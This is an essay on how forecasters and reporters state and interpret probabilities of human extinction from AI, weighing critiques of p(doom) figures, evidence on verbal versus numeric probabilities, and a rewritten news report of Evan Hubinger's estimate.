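Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the most detailed case against relying on the numbers. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by counting similar past cases, deriving it from a theory both accept, or pointing to a record of accurate forecasts. They think nobody can do any of these for extinction by AI.

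Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class. For AI, people have tried using extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk of extinction from an asteroid, even though nobody has seen an impact that large. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how much rarer the larger ones are. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory connects progress in AI with human deaths.

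Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that some of the most serious dangers lack a good reference class. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, but governments still need to ask how likely the next such war is, and whether a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea would make it more likely. Her argument gives good reason to think about the odds, but less to trust any particular figure.

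Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a track record could not reveal a forecaster's habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, this habit affects only one forecast in a hundred, and then only slightly. They calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of coming out ahead on the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts. On the Brier score, another standard measure, each would have to make about a trillion.

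This seems too pessimistic. In their example the two people forecast different events, so luck accounts for most of the difference between their scores. If both answered the same questions, the luck would largely cancel out, and by a rough calculation about 100,000 questions would be enough to tell them apart on the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Large exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that.

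Researchers could therefore find out who exaggerates rare dangers in general, but not whether someone who judges lightning deaths well is any good at judging superintelligence, so the objection holds there. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a partial remedy, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which involves Philip Tetlock, a pioneer of forecasting tournaments. In it, AI systems forecast harms from AI ranging from the loss of a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. People will be able to check the forecasts about smaller harms within a few years. So far the systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

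Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. One reason they give is that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does best to answer towards the top of her range. But an answer of about 5% isn't an exaggeration for someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, because in many such cases the disaster would happen about 5% of the time. Their point about who becomes an AI researcher is stronger. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to enter the field, and they get no regular results to correct them, as a biased pollster does from elections.

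Narayanan and Kapoor don't ask anyone to stop publishing, but they want forecasters to explain their evidence and methods. They praise the 2022 tournament for doing so, but think policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect researchers' answers and report the median. They mainly object to governments restricting AI based on such numbers, because a government should be able to justify a burdensome rule to the people who bear the burden.

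One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably make things worse. Their likely answer, based on a footnote in the essay, is that people who want to limit others' freedom carry the burden of proof. But someone who agrees with Coxon that AI companies are gambling with other people's lives would put that burden on the companies.

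In October 2026 they republished the essay, with a new introduction, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. Narayanan now advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, and the two stress that they object only to forecasts of existential risk. They hope to reach the people who receive the numbers, especially policymakers, who may not realise that no validated method supports them. Reporters could include this point in half a sentence.

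### Prophecies

Michael Vermeer of RAND calls the forecasts "prophecies" because they depend on untestable assumptions. He took another approach, which he describes in Scientific American. With an engineer and a mathematician, he set out in detail how AI could cause extinction, examining nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. According to the Los Angeles Times, they wrote that extinction "cannot be ruled out", but that anyone trying to cause it would have to overcome significant constraints.

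Readers can argue with an analysis like that step by step, which they can't do with a bare 10%. But "cannot be ruled out" is as true of a one-in-a-billion chance as of a one-in-ten chance, so an official would still not know how much to spend on prevention. Low estimates depend on untestable assumptions too. Anyone who puts the risk near zero assumes that a system cleverer than people would not find a route to extinction that people had overlooked.

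### Do forecasts change what happens?

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, author of *Prophecy* (2026), thinks the future is produced rather than predicted, and that predictions of doom can make doom more likely. She told The Irish Times that frightened people may become paralysed, or hand power to someone who doesn't deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety.

A warning can also lead people to prevent what it describes, which is presumably what Hinton hopes for when he gives a number. Researchers debated this at a conference in Vienna on Friday 13 November 2026, described in Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026). They met on that date because Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had named it as doomsday in 1960, after a curve they fitted to past estimates of the world's population reached infinity at about that time.

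The forecast looked good for thirty years. It implied about 5 billion people in 1990, a figure the world had passed in 1987. But as Pielke (2026) points out in *Doomsday Friday*, it implied more than 200 billion for November 2026, when about 8.3 billion people were alive. He says families chose to have fewer children as incomes rose, schooling expanded and cities grew, so the warning probably did little to slow population growth.

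Fear of overpopulation had effects of the kind Véliz describes. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat" to keep the population constant, and in later decades several governments used the same fear to help justify forced sterilisation.

Nobody has measured whether warnings about AI have made the world safer or more dangerous. Many of the proposals that followed Hubinger's post, such as putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, would limit the companies' power. Véliz would still be wary of executives who offer to manage a risk they are increasing. Her objection seems a better reason to report what people could do about a danger than to withhold the estimate.

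### A hunch with a percent sign

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". The odds of dying in a plane crash come from more than a century of aviation records, but she argues that a p(doom) relies on the expert's reputation instead of data. She thinks averaging many experts' answers only turns many baseless numbers into one. A writer for the politics site Talking Points Memo compared trading such estimates to a late-night argument in a student dormitory.

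Narayanan and Kapoor think numbers don't work even as a way to express concern. Experts put a precise-looking number on a vague fear, and policymakers then turn that number back into a vague feeling, as Lina Khan did when she offered 15% as an optimist's estimate.

These are good reasons to label a hunch as a hunch, but weaker reasons to leave the number out, because Hubinger would still have had the hunch and readers would have known less about it. The label would not prevent every mistake. Shendruk herself gives Hubinger's estimate as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", the same date error that several reporters made.

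Harford asks whether people exchange p(doom)s to start a serious conversation about AI or to avoid one. He describes a mainframe manufacturer that had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Its planners had not considered whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles, so even a perfect forecast would not have helped them. Hubinger's estimate has a similar gap, because he didn't say how AI might kill everyone.

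### What people lose without numbers

Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told Rodriguez and Harris that people who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts but rarely state them. Speakers in a hearing, for example, may assume that the risk is big enough to matter without giving a starting estimate. Once someone publishes probabilities, others can say how far they disagree and why. Karger compares this with surveys of professional economic forecasters, which have recorded inflation expectations since the 1960s, so researchers can see how those expectations change.

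Unlike inflation forecasters, who find out within a year or so, extinction forecasters will never learn how wrong they were. Karger also concedes that a policymaker will hesitate to rely on a "black box number" from strangers when her own analysts can explain their reasoning.

Hickman gives an example of how numbers help people follow a danger over time. In December 2021 Metaculus asked its users whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their combined estimate was 34% on 15 December and 45% on 28 January, when President Biden was calling an invasion a "distinct possibility". On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Two days later the estimate rose to 70%, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Someone reading only news articles would have struggled to tell whether the danger was growing.

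Numbers also help people catch mistakes in reasoning, including one of Hickman's. She imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid, and would raise their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand if it happened. Those three figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. If the sceptic had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried", nobody could have spotted the problem.

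Another argument for publishing is that insiders have a duty to tell the public how large they think the risk is. Coxon claimed that many of them soften their fears for the press. Someone who leads a company's safety research and believes that the chance of extinction exceeds 10% would mislead the public by saying only that the risk "deserves attention". Everyone else would share the danger, so it's hard to see why only the insider's colleagues should know his estimate.

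Critics answer that insiders have their own motives. Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else, and some suspect that the warnings are marketing. *The potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (Benthall, 2026) gives a better reason to doubt the figures themselves. It treats risk as the product of the probability of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. If AI helped someone design a deadly virus, the virus would be the direct hazard, and virologists would know more than AI researchers about whether it could kill everyone.

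An insider's estimate is good evidence of what the people building AI believe, and weaker evidence of how likely extinction is. Their beliefs matter because these people help decide how fast AI is developed. That seems reason enough to publish the estimate, with the person's name and job.

### Does a wide spread make the estimates worthless?

In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, and at least a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure very close to zero. Véliz takes such differences as a sign that "we are clueless", much as Hanania did. But she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than the people who gave higher figures, and she could make that comparison only because both sets of figures had been published.

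Sometimes researchers can find out why estimates differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's worried and sceptical groups began their collaboration with estimates of about 25% and 0.1%, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. After 50 to 100 hours each, they largely understood each other's arguments but had hardly converged. The institute then looked for events before 2030 that might bring their estimates closer, and expected the best of these to close only about one percentage point of the gap. Yet the sceptics put the chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work by 2100 at 90%, and the worried group put it at 88%.

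Karger concluded that the two groups differ mainly in when they expect the danger and in how fragile they think the world is. That explanation is more useful to a policymaker than an average of the two estimates. If the sceptics think the danger is real but distant, they may support slow precautions such as safety research.

How much the spread matters also depends on the decision. One of Hanania's readers argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. If a safety rule cut the risk by a tenth, it would lower a 2% chance by 0.2 percentage points and a 17% chance by 1.7 points.

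| Estimated chance of extinction from AI | Expected deaths the rule would prevent |
|---|---|
| 12%, top of the AI experts' middle half | 96 million |
| 3%, the AI experts' median | 24 million |
| 0.25%, bottom of the AI experts' middle half | 2 million |
| 1 in 30 million, college graduates answering as "1 in X" | 27 |

A cheap rule is worth having at any of the experts' figures, but a complete ban on advanced AI would also give up whatever good the technology might do. Someone who puts the risk at 0.25% might reject a ban, while someone who puts it at 12% might accept one. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against calculations like these, because multiplying almost any unexplained probability by eight billion people can make it look decisive. They compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief worthwhile, because the reward would be infinite.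 Their warning is fair, but the policies they prefer, which should help even if the risk is negligible, would still have to be good enough if it is 12%.

Some forecasts may also already assume that people will act to reduce the risk. Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that an optimist may be counting on governments to restrict AI, in which case nobody should quote the low estimate as a reason not to restrict it. Astronomers avoid this problem by calculating the chance of an asteroid impact without any attempt to deflect the asteroid. For AI there is no agreed way to leave human action out, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of ordinary product development. A reporter could ask a forecaster for two figures, one assuming that governments act and one assuming that they don't.

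### Words, numbers or both?

Organisations that publish forecasts mostly prefer words to numbers. In a study of tweets by the US National Weather Service, 99.9% of the forecasts that expressed a probability used words such as "likely". Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, report that several studies have found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers.

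The UN's climate panel has tried to define its terms for probability, so that "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understood these terms as intended. They showed people sentences from the panel's reports with the words alone, with a table of meanings, or with the numbers printed beside the words. Readers came closest to the intended meanings when the numbers were beside the words. Later studies, including one in 24 countries and 17 languages, gave similar results. But Budescu's team didn't test numbers without words, so its results couldn't show whether the words were useful.

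Mandel and Irwin filled that gap with an experiment on 1,202 Americans and Canadians. Participants first saw the scale that NATO's intelligence analysts use, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. They then read a fictional analyst's forecast about the fate of 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the probability as a word, a range, or both, and participants estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

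| What people read | Estimate within the intended range | Estimate of about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

People who saw only a word did badly, even though those in the middle column had just seen the full scale. Their median answer was about 50% whether they had read "likely" or "unlikely". Reading the scale again helped, but they still did worse than people who had numbers in front of them. Even among people who saw a range, about three in ten gave an estimate outside it.

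Adding the word to the range made no measurable difference in this experiment, but it may sometimes do harm. Mandel and Irwin describe a study of a cancer treatment's side effects in which people overestimated the risk much more after reading a word such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10" than after reading the number alone.

On NATO's scale, Hubinger's "more than 10%" would be "unlikely", the same word an analyst would use for 35%. The experiment supports reporting his number. It gives less guidance about estimates such as 0.38% or 1 in 30 million, because it included no probability below 10%. The results also don't show which version would have worried readers more, because Mandel and Irwin asked what people thought the analyst meant.

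### Does stating a range cost trust?

Scientists and officials sometimes leave out their uncertainty for fear of sounding unreliable. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether that fear is justified in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, readers saw figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figures and their source only slightly less. Most of the drop in trust came when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

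Gaertig and Simmons similarly found that people tended to rely more on advisers who gave a range. In both cases, though, the ranges were for quantities that someone could measure or would soon know. A range for the chance of extinction shows how unsure one person feels. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers treat such a range the same way.

Leaving out a forecast's range can be expensive. In 1997, forecasters predicted that the Red River would rise to a record 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota. Residents remembered coming through a 48.8-foot flood in 1979 and weren't greatly alarmed. The river reached 54 feet and caused $2 billion in damage. Pielke explains that the forecast was about 10% too low, a normal error for such forecasts, but nobody had made that margin clear. A forecast of 44 to 54 feet would have included the actual level.

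Hubinger's "more than 10%" has a lower limit but no upper one, so he could have meant 11% or 60%. A reporter could have asked him for an upper limit.

### The aeroplane comparison

Axios compared the 10% to a warning from Boeing's head of safety about the next generation of aircraft, and Hinton used a bus for his comparison. Tom's Hardware wrote in its subheading that Hubinger's figure was slightly below the New York Jets' chance of reaching the 2026 playoffs. All three comparisons give readers a rough sense of how big 10% is, but the football one makes the figure sound like a joke.

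The objection to the aeroplane comparison follows from the contrast Shendruk draws. Airlines have a measured crash rate, so readers may assume that somebody has measured the risk from AI too. This is a fair criticism of the authority the comparison gives the number, but it weakens the conclusion less. Nobody has flown the next generation of aircraft either, so its safety chief could also give only a judgement, and few passengers would board while waiting for better data.

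The aeroplane comparison is more misleading about the choice people face. A passenger can decide not to fly, but people can't individually opt out of the risk of extinction. Grounding an aircraft also harms nobody, whereas delaying AI would mean more deaths if AI would help to cure diseases. Someone who thinks AI's benefits are large could refuse to board the aeroplane and still want AI development to continue.

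Even specialists find it hard to predict which comparisons the public will accept. In 1988, Sandman and two other experts wrote a guide for chemical plant managers that sorted 14 example comparisons by how acceptable people would probably find them. Emilie Roth and colleagues asked four groups of people to judge the same examples and found no correlation with the experts' predictions (*What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, 1990).

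Comparisons may also change people's own estimates, as the list of other probabilities probably did for the college graduates. It is probably safest to compare Hubinger's figure with other people's estimates of the same danger, because those have the same kind of basis.

### One report, rewritten

On 9 September 2026 CBS News ran the headline "Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'". Its first paragraph described the figure as the researcher's belief and added that it covered the next decade. That is better than many reports managed, but the headline has no time frame, and the article doesn't mention that Hubinger gave no method. It also leaves out his caveat about present models, which Financial Express included. A fuller version of the CBS opening might read:

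> **Anthropic safety researcher guesses AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone by 2036**
>
> Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by September 2036. He posted the figure on X as his personal judgement and gave no calculation. He said the risk from today's AI is low, and that he worries about future systems, far more capable than people, that could emerge once AI improves itself.

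The headline is four words longer than the original, and the paragraph is about twice as long. Experiments support only some of the changes.

| Change or choice | Support |
|---|---|
| Keeps "more than 10%" instead of "a serious risk" | Mandel and Irwin: readers understand numbers better than words |
| Puts no adjective beside the number | The study of cancer side effects, on a different kind of risk |
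| Admits that the figure is a guess without a calculation | Partly van der Bles and colleagues, who found that admitting uncertainty costs little trust; "guesses" is a judgement |
| Replaces "within the next decade" with "by September 2036" | Judgement, prompted by the reports that changed the date to 2030 |
| Replaces "could kill" with "will kill" | Judgement about what Hubinger meant, which a reporter should check with him |
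| Separates today's AI from future systems | Judgement |
| Leaves out the aeroplane | Judgement |

A news story should give other people's estimates in its second paragraph. Viscusi found that people give more weight to the more alarming of two accounts. That is a reason to quote medians, such as the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, instead of Yampolskiy's 99.99%. The reporter would need to say that these medians cover a much longer period than Hubinger's estimate.

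"Guesses" is the riskiest word. Hinton calls all such estimates guesses, but some readers may take the word to mean that Hubinger hadn't thought about the question. "Estimates" would be fairer to him, but it suggests a calculation. An editor could settle this by showing each version to a few hundred readers and asking them, ten minutes later, what might happen, by when, who thinks so and how he arrived at the number.
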